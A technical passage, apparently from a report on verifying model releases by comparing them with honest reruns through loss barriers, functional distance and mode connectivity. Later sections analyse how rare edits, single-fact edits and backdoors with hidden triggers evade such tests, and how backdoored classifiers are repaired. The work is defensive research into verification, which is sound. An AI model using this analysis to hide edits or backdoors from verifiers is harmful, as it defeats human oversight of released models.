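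Before alignment, the barriers are very large. The two largest Pythia models each have a perplexity of about 13, meaning they are about as uncertain as if they were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Halfway between their weights, the perplexity is 558. For the OLMo pair, it reaches about 36,000.

These results are encouraging for the release test. Ito and colleagues found that extremely wide image classifiers can connect without shared history, which would make a missing barrier uninformative. The results show no sign of this in language models of up to 7 billion weights. If a release of this kind did connect without alignment to a rerun, that would be strong evidence of shared history.

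After alignment, most of the barriers are small. The method uses the attention symmetries described earlier and a rotation symmetry of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each transformer layer reads from and adds its result to. Rotating this list throughout the network and reversing the rotation wherever a layer reads it leaves the output unchanged, provided that the normalization layers' own weights have first been merged into neighbouring layers. In the largest Pythia model, the stream has 4,096 numbers, which allows more than 8 million independent rotations. As with the attention symmetries, matching neurons alone would not undo such a rotation.

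The method first matches weights, then adjusts the continuous transformations of both models to lower the loss of their mixtures on WikiText training passages. This took about a day on four GPUs for the two largest pairs.

The mixtures seem to learn something about WikiText during alignment. An aligned mixture of 90% of one large Pythia model and 10% of the other has a perplexity below 10, while both originals are at about 13. The convexity gap, which accounts for this dip, is about 0.48 when calculated from the paper's perplexities, more than twice the reported barrier of 0.18. The aligned mixtures also did worse than the originals on commonsense questions, so low loss on the text used for alignment doesn't mean that the merged model is as good as the originals.

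These results are another reason not to align models before running the release test, since alignment can lower the barrier between models trained on different data. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on a version with duplicates removed. The two Hugging Face models had even less similar data, with one trained on the Pile and the other on a selection of educational web pages. Alignment still reduced the barrier between them from 7.50 to 0.55.

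### Averaging as indirect evidence

Developers sometimes average several fine-tuned models because the result performs better than any one of them. For two models, the average is the midpoint of the interpolation path, so if it performs well, there is no high barrier at that point. Wortsman and colleagues had more success averaging image classifiers than text classifiers, according to Juneja and colleagues, who suggest that averages of text classifiers sometimes fall on a barrier. That would fit Juneja and colleagues' own results.

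The same reasoning applies to pre-training. A developer might train several copies of a model from one late checkpoint, with different data orders, and average them into the final release. If the average of two such copies had a loss as low as either copy's, that would be evidence that the checkpoint was past the stability onset.

A good average of more than two copies is weaker evidence that the copies are linearly connected. For example, a low-loss valley could be shaped like a Y, with one model at the end of each arm. The average of the three models lies at the centre, where the loss is low, but the straight line between any two of them crosses the high-loss region between the arms. Failed averages may also go unreported, since a developer has little reason to publish a model that got worse. The losses of individual pairs would be more useful to a verifier than the success of the final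 average.

### AdamW and Muon

Some developers now train language models with a newer optimizer called Muon instead of the usual AdamW, a version of Adam. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, studied how this choice affects the solutions that training reaches. In small GPT-2-style language models, they found a substantial barrier on the straight line between two models trained with the same optimizer. Curved low-loss paths connected such models, and even a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon.

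Their theory concerns the limits that each optimizer puts on the weights, given weight decay of strength λ. If training with AdamW converges, no single weight can be larger than 1/λ. With Muon, the limit applies to each weight matrix, which can't stretch any input by a factor of more than 1/λ. For λ = 0.1, both limits are 10.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for wide enough networks with one hidden layer, all the perfect solutions within one optimizer's limits form a connected set. They also construct a small network where AdamW and Muon reach perfect solutions that no path can connect without raising the loss. The proofs allow curved paths, so they don't predict the result of a linear interpolation test.

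An undisclosed change of optimizer could in principle cause a barrier between a release and its reruns, but the barrier alone wouldn't identify the cause. The singular values of the weight matrices, which describe how strongly each matrix stretches inputs in different directions, may be more informative. In the layer that Zhang and colleagues show, AdamW left a few unusually large singular values, while Muon's were more concentrated. Reordering neurons doesn't change these values, so a verifier could compare them between the release and the reruns even if the models had ended up in different basins. It is unclear how reliably this comparison would reveal the optimizer in larger models.

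### Branching points still to measure

Juneja and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues tested language models of up to about a billion weights, with copies that branched at the start of fine-tuning or during it. Kwok and colleagues used early pre-training checkpoints, but both copies switched to a fine-tuning task from there. The models of up to 7 billion weights in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* shared no branching point. None of this work shows at what point in pre-training two copies of a language model could branch, finish pre-training on different data orders, and still be linearly connected.

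That experiment would be practical for a billion-weight model. Each of Chang and colleagues' full runs took 745 GPU-hours, so training two copies from a checkpoint at 80% of pre-training would take about 300 GPU-hours, and training two from a checkpoint at 20% would take about 1,200. If there were a barrier between the copies from 80%, a verifier of that recipe would have to rely on a later checkpoint, and the rerun would check less than a fifth of the training.

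## Functional distance and how it differs from a barrier

A loss barrier measures how much the loss rises when two models' weights are mixed. Functional distance measures how much the outputs of the two models themselves differ on the same inputs. Either can be large while the other is zero. The two networks that compute |x| with their neurons in a different order have a barrier of 1 between them but always give the same answer. Two classifiers in the same basin can both be right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different images.

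The release test needs functional distance because a small edit may leave a model in the same basin as the honest reruns, with little or no barrier between them. Most functional measures also require only the models' outputs, so a verifier could use them on a release whose weights no longer correspond to a rerun's, for instance because the developer compressed it.

### Measures on the two endpoints

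Write p_R(x) and p_M(x) for the probabilities that the rerun and the released model give to each possible answer on input x. The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which their top answers differ:

D_class = (inputs with different top answers) / (all inputs)

For a language model, each position in a text counts as an input, and the top answer is the most probable next token.

D_class ignores confidence. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes several measures that use the full probabilities. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over all inputs:

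D_JS = mean of ½ KL(p_R ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_M ‖ m), with m = ½(p_R + p_M)

KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p_k log(p_k / q_k) over all answers k. It is zero when the two distributions match and has no upper limit. D_JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the same whichever model comes first and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69.

Frankle and colleagues also compared the losses ℓ on individual examples:

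D_loss = √ Σ [ℓ_R(x_i) − ℓ_M(x_i)]²

Two models can have the same average loss and still be far apart on this measure, if their high losses fall on different examples. However, D_loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. The measures can therefore disagree, as they do for these three invented pairs of outputs on a picture of a cat:

| Rerun (cat, dog, frog) | Released model (cat, dog, frog) | Different answer? | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Difference in loss |
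|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | No | 0.063 | 0.41 |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0 | 0.20, 0, 0.80 | Yes | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.51, 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0.51, 0 | Yes | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

In the second row, one model's answer is "dog" and the other's is "frog", but their losses match because both give "cat" a probability of 0.2. In the third row, a shift of two percentage points changes the answer. The divergence is the best default of the three, since it is zero only if the outputs match on every input.

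Representational similarity compares what happens inside the models. Kwok and colleagues recorded the output of each network's last block of layers on 1,000 inputs. For each network, they computed how similar these internal outputs were for every pair of inputs. They then measured the angle between the two resulting tables of similarities, a distance called angular CKA:

D_rep = arccos( HSIC(X, Y) / √[HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)] )

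X and Y are the internal outputs of the two networks, and HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) measures how closely their similarity tables match. The distance is 0 if the tables have the same pattern and π/2 if they have nothing in common. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect it, because the tables compare inputs with inputs. (The formula printed in *The Butterfly Effect* lacks the square root, without which two identical networks would not generally be at distance 0.)

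Weight distance is a poor substitute for any of these. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) found that the ratio of functional distance to weight distance between points along a training run fell as training went on and levelled off around the time the test error did. A shift in weights of the same size can therefore mean a large change in behaviour early in training and a smaller one later.

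### Disagreement inside and outside a basin

A barrier test would make functional distance redundant if models in the same basin always behaved alike. In an appendix, Frankle and colleagues tested this for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by counting how many images two copies classified differently for every branching point.

For the full networks, the number of images on which the copies disagreed stayed about the same wherever they branched, except that it declined gradually at the latest branching points for two variants of ResNet-20. Frankle and colleagues saw no relationship between this number and the barrier. When copies of a ResNet-20 branched at initialization, mixtures between them did no better than random guessing, yet the copies disagreed on about as many images as copies that shared a basin. The distance between per-example losses showed largely the same pattern.

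The pruned networks, which had most of their weights deleted, behaved differently. Copies of the pruned ResNet-20 that branched at initialization classified about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images differently from one another. The number fell to about 350 when the copies branched at step 1,000, by which time the network was stable.

Part of that drop has nothing to do with basins. The stable copies were also more accurate, and two models can't disagree on an image that both classify correctly. The number of disagreements is therefore at most the sum of the two models' mistakes, which it reaches if they never err on the same image. Dividing by this maximum corrects for accuracy:

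D_corrected = (differences) / (mistakes by one model + mistakes by the other)

The unstable copies each got about 11% of the images wrong, so they could have differed on at most 2,200 images. They differed on half that many. The stable copies each got 8.5% wrong, so they could have differed on at most 1,700, and they differed on 21% of that number. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the drop in disagreement.

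The same figures give a minimum for how many mistakes the copies had in common. The stable copies made 850 mistakes each and had only 350 differences, so they must have shared at least 675 of their mistakes, or 79%. The unstable copies must have shared at least 550 of their 1,100 mistakes, or 50%.

A verifier should report both the corrected and uncorrected figures. Suppose a rerun gets 8% of images wrong and an edited release gets 12% wrong. They must differ on at least 4% of images because their error rates differ, and they can differ on up to 20%. Two reruns with 8% error each can differ on up to 16%. The correction divides the release's disagreements by the larger maximum, 20%, so it could make an inferior release look closer to the reruns than it is.

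Most releases are not pruned in this way, so the result for full networks matters more for the test. A later branching point lowers the barriers between honest reruns, but it may do little to reduce how often they disagree. Similarly, Kwok and colleagues found that the representational distance between their networks was above zero even when the barrier was zero. They suggest that linearly connected networks can still perform differently on individual examples.

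### Measures along the path

A verifier who is already computing mixtures for the barrier can also record their outputs. Write f(θ; x) for a model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, and θ_α for the mixture (1 − α)θ_R + αθ_M. The first path measure is the distance from the rerun's outputs:

T(α) = mean over x of ‖f(θ_α; x) − f(θ_R; x)‖

T starts at zero and ends at the functional distance between the rerun and the release. It shows where along the path the behaviour changes.

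The second measure is how far the mixture's outputs deviate from a weighted average of the endpoints' outputs:

V(α) = mean over x of ‖f(θ_α; x) − [(1 − α) f(θ_R; x) + α f(θ_M; x)]‖

V is zero at both ends. If V is zero along the whole path, averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the outputs, and T rises in a straight line. The verifier can compute both measures on unlabelled inputs.

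In the |x| example, the endpoints have identical outputs, so the weighted average of their outputs is |x| for every α. The mixture's output is |1 − 2α| times |x|, so T and V both rise from zero to the mean of |x| at the midpoint (0.80 if x follows a standard normal distribution) and fall back to zero.

### Features that blend

There is some reason to expect V to be small between honest reruns. Zhou, Yang and colleagues, in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), studied a property they call layerwise linear feature connectivity. Let f_ℓ(θ; x) be the features at layer ℓ, meaning the list of numbers that the layer passes on when the network processes x. Two models have the property if, for every layer and every α, there is some positive number c with

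c · f_ℓ(θ_α; x) = (1 − α) f_ℓ(θ_R; x) + α f_ℓ(θ_M; x)

The mixture's features then point in the same direction as the weighted average of the two models' features, but may differ in length.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on pairs of image classifiers that had branched late enough to be linearly connected. Their ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies branched after 5 of 160 epochs, and their ResNet-50 copies after 14 of 90. For each test image, they measured the angle between the mixture's features and the weighted average of the two copies' features at α = ¼, ½ and ¾. Although the two copies' features clearly differed from each other, the angles were close to zero in almost every layer, and c was usually close to 1. For independently trained networks, the mixture's features were much further from the average.

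This is surprising, because a network is not a linear function of its weights. Zhou and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough to produce the property, with c equal to 1. The first concerns the relu function:

relu((1 − α)a + αb) = (1 − α) relu(a) + α relu(b)

Here a and b are the values that reach the same neuron in the two models. At the midpoint, both sides equal 3 if the values are 2 and 4, but if they are 2 and −4, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The equation holds when the two values have the same sign, so corresponding neurons need to be active on the same inputs for it to hold.

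The second condition, commutativity, concerns the weights W of a layer and the features H that enter it:

(W_R − W_M)(H_R − H_M) = 0

The two models can have different weights and different features, but the difference in weights multiplied by the difference in features must be zero. In the connected pairs, this product was negligible compared with the differences themselves. Zhou and colleagues also attached early layers from one network directly to later layers from the other, and the combined network still worked.

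### What a large deviation could reveal

If honest reruns blend in this way, V should be small between any two of them. A release that blended poorly with all of them would stand out, perhaps even where the loss stayed flat. V can change when the loss does not, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while V covers every output.

If V is exactly zero on the evaluation inputs, there can be no loss barrier on those inputs, at least when the baseline is the straight line between the endpoint losses. This is because classification loss is convex in the logits, so the loss of averaged logits is never higher than the average of the two losses. Zhou and colleagues prove a weaker result for the error rate. If the property holds and neither model's error exceeds ε, no mixture's error exceeds 2ε, because a mixture can misclassify an input only if at least one of the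 original models does. A mixture of two models with 8% error could still have up to 16% error.

A small V is much weaker evidence that a release is honest. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained network on different tasks, such as recognizing digits rotated by different angles or separate sets of five CIFAR-100 classes. The copies' features blended along the path even though the models were not linearly connected in loss. This is compatible with the convexity argument, since the features matched only approximately and the comparison ignored their length. Fine-tuning a model on undisclosed data is similar, so its features might also blend with those of the honest reruns.

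V can also be large for harmless reasons. When Ito and colleagues averaged very wide networks, the signals shrank from layer to layer but the accuracy barely changed. This shrinking would still increase V. Measuring the angle between outputs, as Zhou and colleagues did with features, avoids this problem. Ito and colleagues found that, without reordering neurons, commutativity almost never held beyond the input layer. Networks can therefore be connected in accuracy without meeting the conditions that Zhou and colleagues identified.

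Other internal statistics can be misleading. In *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how much information a network's features share with the weights of its final classification layer. It normally rises during training along with accuracy. But on a path between two CIFAR-10 classifiers, it rose further in the middle, where accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. Song and colleagues could not explain this rise.

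Zhou and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers and compared only honestly trained models. V is therefore a candidate measure, and a verifier would first have to check that it is small and consistent across reruns of the recipe in question.

### Rare edits vanish in the average

All of these measures depend on which inputs the verifier uses. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) defines the ideal functional distance as the disagreement between two networks averaged over the whole input space, but a verifier has to use a sample. If an edit affects only rare inputs, it changes the average too little to be distinguished from the ordinary differences between honest runs.

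Suppose that honest runs disagree on 10.7% of inputs, as Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers did. On 10,000 test inputs, that is 1,070 differences. An edit that changes the answer on one input in a million would add at most 0.01 differences on average. There is a 99% chance that none of the test inputs is affected, in which case the model's outputs on them are identical before and after the edit.

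Even if honest runs always had the same underlying rate of disagreement, the count would vary with the choice of inputs. Its standard deviation would be

√(10,000 × 0.107 × 0.893) ≈ 31

An edit would have to affect about 70 of the 10,000 inputs to raise the count by two standard deviations.

A larger sample helps only slowly, because the edit's contribution grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number. To detect an edit that affects one input in a million, the verifier would need hundreds of billions of inputs. Even that many would not be enough in practice, because the underlying rate also differs from one pair of honest runs to another. A variation of 0.1 percentage points would be a thousand times the edit's contribution, and extra inputs would not reduce it.

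Choosing a different measure doesn't solve the problem. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.69 on any one input, so an edit this rare adds less than 0.0000007 to its average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between probabilities. If the edit cut the probability of an answer from nearly 1 to one in a billion, the divergence on that input would be about 21, which adds 0.00002 to the average. Taking the largest difference instead of the average would avoid dilution, but only if the sample included an affected input. The verifier would also have to tell that input apart from the roughly 1,070 on which honest models disagree.

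Barriers and the two path measures are also averages over inputs, so dilution affects them in the same way. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) found that along the straight line between a pre-trained model and a fine-tuned one, accuracy on the fine-tuning task changed independently of accuracy on unrelated tasks. A verifier who evaluated such a path only on the unrelated tasks could miss the change the fine-tuning was meant to produce.

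### Choosing inputs on purpose

Dilution stops being a problem if the verifier can find inputs that activate the edit. Suppose the verifier uses 200 prompts, half of which contain a backdoor's trigger, and the backdoor changes the answer on every prompt that contains it. If honest models disagree at the same 10.7% rate, they will differ on about 21 prompts, while the edited model will differ from an honest one on about 111. The standard deviation of the honest count is about 4, so even this small test would leave little doubt.

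With 1,000 prompts, an edit that is active on about 22 of them would raise the count by two standard deviations, so the verifier doesn't need to be right about half of the prompts. But that share is still about 22,000 times higher than one in a million, and the verifier can only reach it by suspecting something specific.

How specific depends on the edit. If a developer has made a model recommend its own products, the verifier only has to think to ask about products. If the edit weakens the model's refusals, a collection of harmful requests will probably reveal it. But if a backdoor responds only to one string of eight lowercase letters, knowing that it exists would not be enough to find it by guessing, because there are about 209 billion possible strings.

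On well-chosen inputs, testing models along the interpolation path adds little to testing the endpoints. Suppose that on triggered inputs the correct answer's logit is 4 higher than a harmful answer's in the rerun and 12 lower in the release. If the logits interpolate linearly, a mixture with weight α on the release has a margin of 4 − 16α for the correct answer, so the error rate on these inputs jumps from 0% to 100% at α = ¼. That is 75 percentage points above the straight line between the endpoints' error rates, so there is a large error barrier even though the loss has none. But the verifier would already have seen from the endpoints that only the rerun answers correctly.

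Targeted inputs need their own baseline from the reruns, because honest models may disagree more on them than on ordinary data. For example, Chang and colleagues' language models differed in which jailbreak prompts worked on them even when they shared a seed. The verifier also has to account for how many suspicions it tests. With nineteen reruns, a single comparison has a false alarm rate of one in twenty. If the verifier repeats it with twenty sets of prompts and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The verifier should therefore choose the sets before looking at the release and either combine them into one score or require a more extreme result on each.

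## Whether an edit creates a barrier

The release test assumes that an edited model either leaves the basin that honest reruns share or stays inside it but differs more in function from the reruns than they differ from one another. Leaving the basin would be more convenient for a verifier, because a barrier can show up on ordinary data. But a short calculation suggests that small edits should not create a barrier. Few experiments have tested edited models, and most of them measured something other than the ordinary loss along the line between a release and a rerun.

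### Inside a single bowl

The difference between the released model's weights and the rerun's has two parts:

d = θ_M − θ_R = r + δ

Here r is the difference that training noise alone would have produced, and δ is the edit. An honest release has δ = 0.

Suppose that the loss is quadratic in the region containing both models, meaning that its Hessian H is the same everywhere in the region. Suppose also that the loss curves downward in no direction, so that the region is shaped like a bowl or a trough. If g is the gradient at the rerun, the loss of the mixture at α is

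L(α) = L(0) + α gᵀd + ½α² dᵀHd

Setting α = 1 gives the release's loss, L(1) = L(0) + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd. Subtracting the straight line between the endpoint losses cancels the gradient terms and leaves

L(α) − [(1 − α) L(0) + α L(1)] = −½α(1 − α) dᵀHd

Without downward curvature, dᵀHd can't be negative, so the loss along the path never rises above the line. B_line is therefore zero for every edit that keeps the release inside the region. B_mean can be positive, but here it always equals half the difference between the endpoint losses, which the verifier already knows.

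The edit changes only how far the path sags below the line. At the midpoint, this sag is dᵀHd/8. (The convexity gap that Juneja and colleagues use is zero too, because no part of such a path has a barrier.)

The formula from Singh and colleagues for the height of a barrier looks almost the same but has the opposite sign, because it assumes that both models have reached a minimum. If two models are in a single bowl and the loss curves upward along the line between them, at least one of them is not at a minimum. If both are at minima with upward curvature, the loss has to rise and fall again between them, so no quadratic describes the path. A verifier doesn't need to decide in advance which formula applies, because the measured losses along the path will lie either above or below the straight line between the two models' losses.

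### An edit smaller than the noise

Honest pairs also have a sag, so detecting an edit this way depends on whether the edit changes the sag noticeably. For example, a model might have three weights, with loss curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.01, and two honest training runs might differ by r = (0.1, 0.3, 5). Most of that distance is in the flattest direction, as expected if training noise moves models furthest where the loss curves least.

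| Edit δ | dᵀHd | Sag at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.440 | 0.0550 |
| (0.02, 0, 0) | 0.484 | 0.0605 |
| (−0.02, 0, 0) | 0.404 | 0.0505 |

Both edits act in the steepest direction, where an edit of a given size has the most effect. If the sag varies by 0.01 between honest pairs, neither edit would be visible.

The same edit can increase the sag or reduce it because

dᵀHd = rᵀHr + 2rᵀHδ + δᵀHδ

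In the second row of the table, the middle term is 0.04 and the last is 0.004. For a small edit the middle term dominates, and its sign depends on which side of the rerun the release landed on. More reruns don't average this term away, because although each rerun has its own random offset, the verifier compares them all with the same release, whose offset is fixed.

An edit to the first weight that pointed away from the rerun would have to be about 0.06 to raise the sag by 0.02, which is twice the honest variation. An edit that pointed toward the rerun would first bring the two models closer together, so it would have to be about 0.26, more than twice the honest difference in that weight. In the flattest direction, even an edit pointing away from the rerun would have to be 1.4.

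Interpolating one layer at a time might make an edit easier to detect. Singh and colleagues extend their barrier formula to this case, mixing the two models' weights in a single layer and taking the other layers from one model. In the example, if the first weight were a layer of its own, the two edits would change its sag from the honest value of 0.0125 to 0.018 or 0.008. Those are changes of 44% and 36%, compared with 10% and 8% for the whole model. The comparison would be more sensitive only if honest runs also varied less in that layer, which nobody appears to have measured.

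### Outside the bowl

Part of the conclusion still holds for real losses, which are not quadratic. A function that curves upward everywhere stays below the straight line between any two of its points. A barrier above that line therefore requires the loss to curve downward somewhere on the path.

The toy loss from earlier sections, (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², curves downward between about −0.58 and 0.58. Suppose that the rerun is at the minimum at 1, and that an edit pushes the release from there toward the other minimum at −1:

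| Position of the release | Loss of the release | B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.00 |

No barrier appears until the release has passed 1/3, by which point its loss has risen to 0.79. A verifier would notice the higher loss long before a barrier appeared. When the edit moves the release to the other minimum, the release's loss returns to zero and the barrier is highest. The barrier is most useful in this case, when the release performs as well as the reruns but sits in a different low-loss region.

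Even if the loss is irregular, a small edit can't create a high barrier unless the loss is very steep. Adding an edit δ to the release shifts the mixture at α by αδ. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance in the region, the loss of that mixture changes by at most αK‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the edit. The corresponding point on the straight line between the endpoint losses also changes by at most αK‖δ‖, so the edit can raise B_line by at most 2K‖δ‖. With K = 1 and an edit of length 0.02, the limit is 0.04. Because this limits only the increase caused by the edit, it also applies when honest runs already have a barrier between them.

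Fine-tuning offers another reason to expect no barrier. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) cites a 2018 theory by Chizat and colleagues that a network's outputs are approximately linear in its weights within a small neighbourhood of the starting point. If a rerun and a release both stay in that neighbourhood, their logits change approximately linearly along the path between them, which rules out a loss barrier even on the inputs that the edit targets. Fine-tuning doesn't always stay in such a neighbourhood, however, since Juneja and colleagues found fine-tuned BERT models in separate basins.

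The calculation for a single bowl doesn't apply if someone has reordered the model's neurons, because the straight line between the original and reordered weights can leave the bowl.

### Changing one fact

Some of the smallest deliberate edits to language models replace a single fact. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which does this by adding a matrix of the form uvᵀ to one of the model's weight matrices. A later method, MEMIT, extends the approach to thousands of facts at once.

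It is possible to work out how such an edit affects the interpolation path. Let W be the matrix and h the list of numbers that enters it, so that its output is Wh. A mixture that contains a fraction α of the edit has the output

Wh + α(vᵀh)u

The edit therefore has no effect on an input for which vᵀh = 0. An editor who wants to change one fact and leave the rest alone will look for a v that makes vᵀh close to zero on most inputs. The curvature of the loss in the direction of the edit is

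δᵀHδ = mean over inputs of (vᵀh)² uᵀGu

where G is the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This is an average over inputs, so a rare fact contributes very little to it.

Suppose the edit affects one token in 10,000, and the quantity inside the average is 10 for those tokens and 0 for the rest. Then δᵀHδ is 0.001, which adds 0.000125 to the sag. The term that combines the edit with the honest difference can be larger, but it can't exceed 2√(rᵀHr · δᵀHδ). With rᵀHr = 0.44, as in the example with three weights, the whole change in the sag is at most about 0.005, which is half the assumed variation between honest pairs.

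Many edits together are easier to detect than one. If an editor changed 100 such facts and the edits didn't interact, δᵀHδ would be 0.1, which would add 0.0125 to the sag. But if the honest version of the release sat at the bottom of the bowl, the same edits would raise the release's own loss by ½δᵀHδ, or 0.05. That is four times as much, so the release's loss would be a better place to look than the sag.

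Studies of repeated editing confirm that accumulated changes can damage a model. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) cites earlier work linking this damage to the edited matrix's condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix stretches an input. A verifier could compare condition numbers between the release and the reruns without interpolating.

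No one seems to have published an interpolation test between an honest rerun and a language model edited in this way. The nearest work may be *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026). Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, so it is also a kind of edit. But the paper is about how unlearning works, not how to verify a release.

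### What a barrier implies about mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether a barrier shows that two models work differently. They treat each input as a combination of independent attributes, such as the shape of an object and the background behind it. An intervention changes only one attribute. A model is invariant to an intervention if the change doesn't increase its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions.

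For example, one classifier might recognize boats by their shape and another by the water around them. Both could do equally well on ordinary photographs. Putting the boats on random backgrounds would lower only the second classifier's accuracy, so the two models are mechanistically dissimilar.

The team conjectures that if two low-loss models can't be linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries such as the order of neurons, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, and support it with experiments on larger image classifiers.

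The converse doesn't follow, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge, because two models can rely on different inputs without a barrier between them. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the evaluation data. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both perfect on this data, and so is every weighted average of them, so there is no barrier. But the first model uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂. If someone replaced x₂ with unrelated values, the first would still be perfect and the second would fail.

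Lubana and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional and mainly theoretical. They suggest that linear connectivity between dissimilar models requires their mechanisms to be similarly complex. A developer's edit could meet that condition. For example, replacing one company's name with another's in a model's recommendations doesn't obviously make the mechanism more complex.

The conjecture would be useful to a verifier because it would make a barrier evidence about behaviour. But how much it implies depends on the list of interventions. With a long enough list, almost any two networks would differ on at least one item and so count as dissimilar. With a short list, two honest runs could have a barrier between them and still be invariant to everything on it. A difference in mechanism also doesn't show that a model was edited. Juneja and colleagues' BERT models differed in how they used word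 order, though nobody had tampered with them.

### Fine-tuning with a small or large learning rate

To test the conjecture, Lubana and colleagues added a misleading shortcut to CIFAR-10. In a chosen share of the training images, they drew a small box whose position indicated the correct class. Networks learn to use the box because reading its position is easier than recognizing the object. The team could then remove the box, move it at random, or keep it and replace the rest of the image.

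They first compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained with and without boxes. They found no barrier-free straight path between the two kinds, even after matching the neurons, but easily found low-loss curves. This fits the conjecture, but the classifiers came from separate training runs, which often have barriers between them for other reasons.

The second experiment is closer to an edited release. The team took classifiers that relied on the box and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without boxes. With a small or medium initial learning rate, the fine-tuned model generally stayed linearly connected to the original when the evaluation images had boxes, and both models responded similarly when the boxes changed. With a large learning rate, a barrier formed and the fine-tuned model no longer depended on the box. A barrier also formed, even at small learning rates, if the box had perfectly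 predicted the class during the original training. In that case, the original model had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so fine-tuning had no useful features to build on.

In a related experiment, the team fine-tuned ResNet-18 classifiers on only 2,500 images without boxes. These are the results for models whose original training set had boxes in 60% of its images:

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, no box | Accuracy, correct box | Accuracy, box moved at random | Agreement with the box, image replaced |
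|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Deliberate barrier | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models still depended heavily on the box. They did well without it, but followed it when it was present, even if it pointed to the wrong class.

The last row shows a method that Lubana and colleagues designed to change the mechanism. It adds two terms to the training loss. One pushes the loss toward 1 at random points on the straight line back to the original model, which creates a barrier. The other makes the network's average internal features for each class the same with and without the box. The resulting model ignored the box almost completely. They found that both terms were necessary, so a barrier alone doesn't determine which mechanism the new model uses.

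The learning-rate results are mixed evidence for the release test. Connected models behaved alike in these experiments, so the test would have missed only fine-tuning that changed little. But the fine-tuning changed how the model treated an attribute that appeared in most of the training images. An edit to rare behaviour can leave the treatment of common attributes unchanged, and these results give no reason to expect a barrier in that case. The size of the change also varied. When 90% of the original images had boxes, fine-tuning at a medium learning rate raised accuracy on images with a randomly placed box to 49.6%, compared with 15.3% at a small learning rate, although both models still relied on the box to some extent.

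### Barriers measured on triggered images

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) reports that backdoored image classifiers and their repaired versions lie in different basins. Since repaired models are made by training the backdoored ones further, this seems to show that a change late in a model's history can create a barrier.

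The claim depends on the team's choice to measure the path only on test images that contained the trigger. They recorded the share of these images on which the backdoor failed, which they call the backdoor error. This error is close to 0% for the backdoored model and close to 100% for a repaired one, so it has to rise along the path whether or not the models share a basin.

Researchers normally measure loss barriers between models of similar quality. *BUMP* (2026) explicitly defines the barrier for two models with approximately equal losses. The endpoints in Min and colleagues' experiment, however, differ in loss about as much as they could.

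The error along the path does rise faster than a straight line between the endpoint errors. The team's most thorough repair used images with the real trigger and the correct labels. Along the path to that model, the backdoor mostly stopped working once the repaired model made up about 20% of the mixture. The straight line is at about 20% error there, so the measured error is nearly 80 points above it.

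That still doesn't require a barrier in the loss. The triggered-input example in the previous section had an error barrier of 75 points and no loss barrier. Backdoor error alone isn't enough to distinguish that case from two separate basins.

Min and colleagues also interpolated between the thoroughly repaired model and versions repaired by other methods. Backdoor error stayed high throughout these paths, so they concluded that the repaired models share a basin. This comparison is fairer because the endpoints are equal, but it again covers only triggered images.

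All of these measurements require the trigger, and a verifier who already knew it wouldn't need them. Still, the results show that interpolation can reveal how a backdoor responds to partial repair. With the less thorough repair methods, the backdoor's success rate rose back above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. To strengthen these repairs, Min and colleagues compute each training update at a point slightly back along the path toward the backdoored model. Larger steps back moved the repaired model further from the backdoored one but slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

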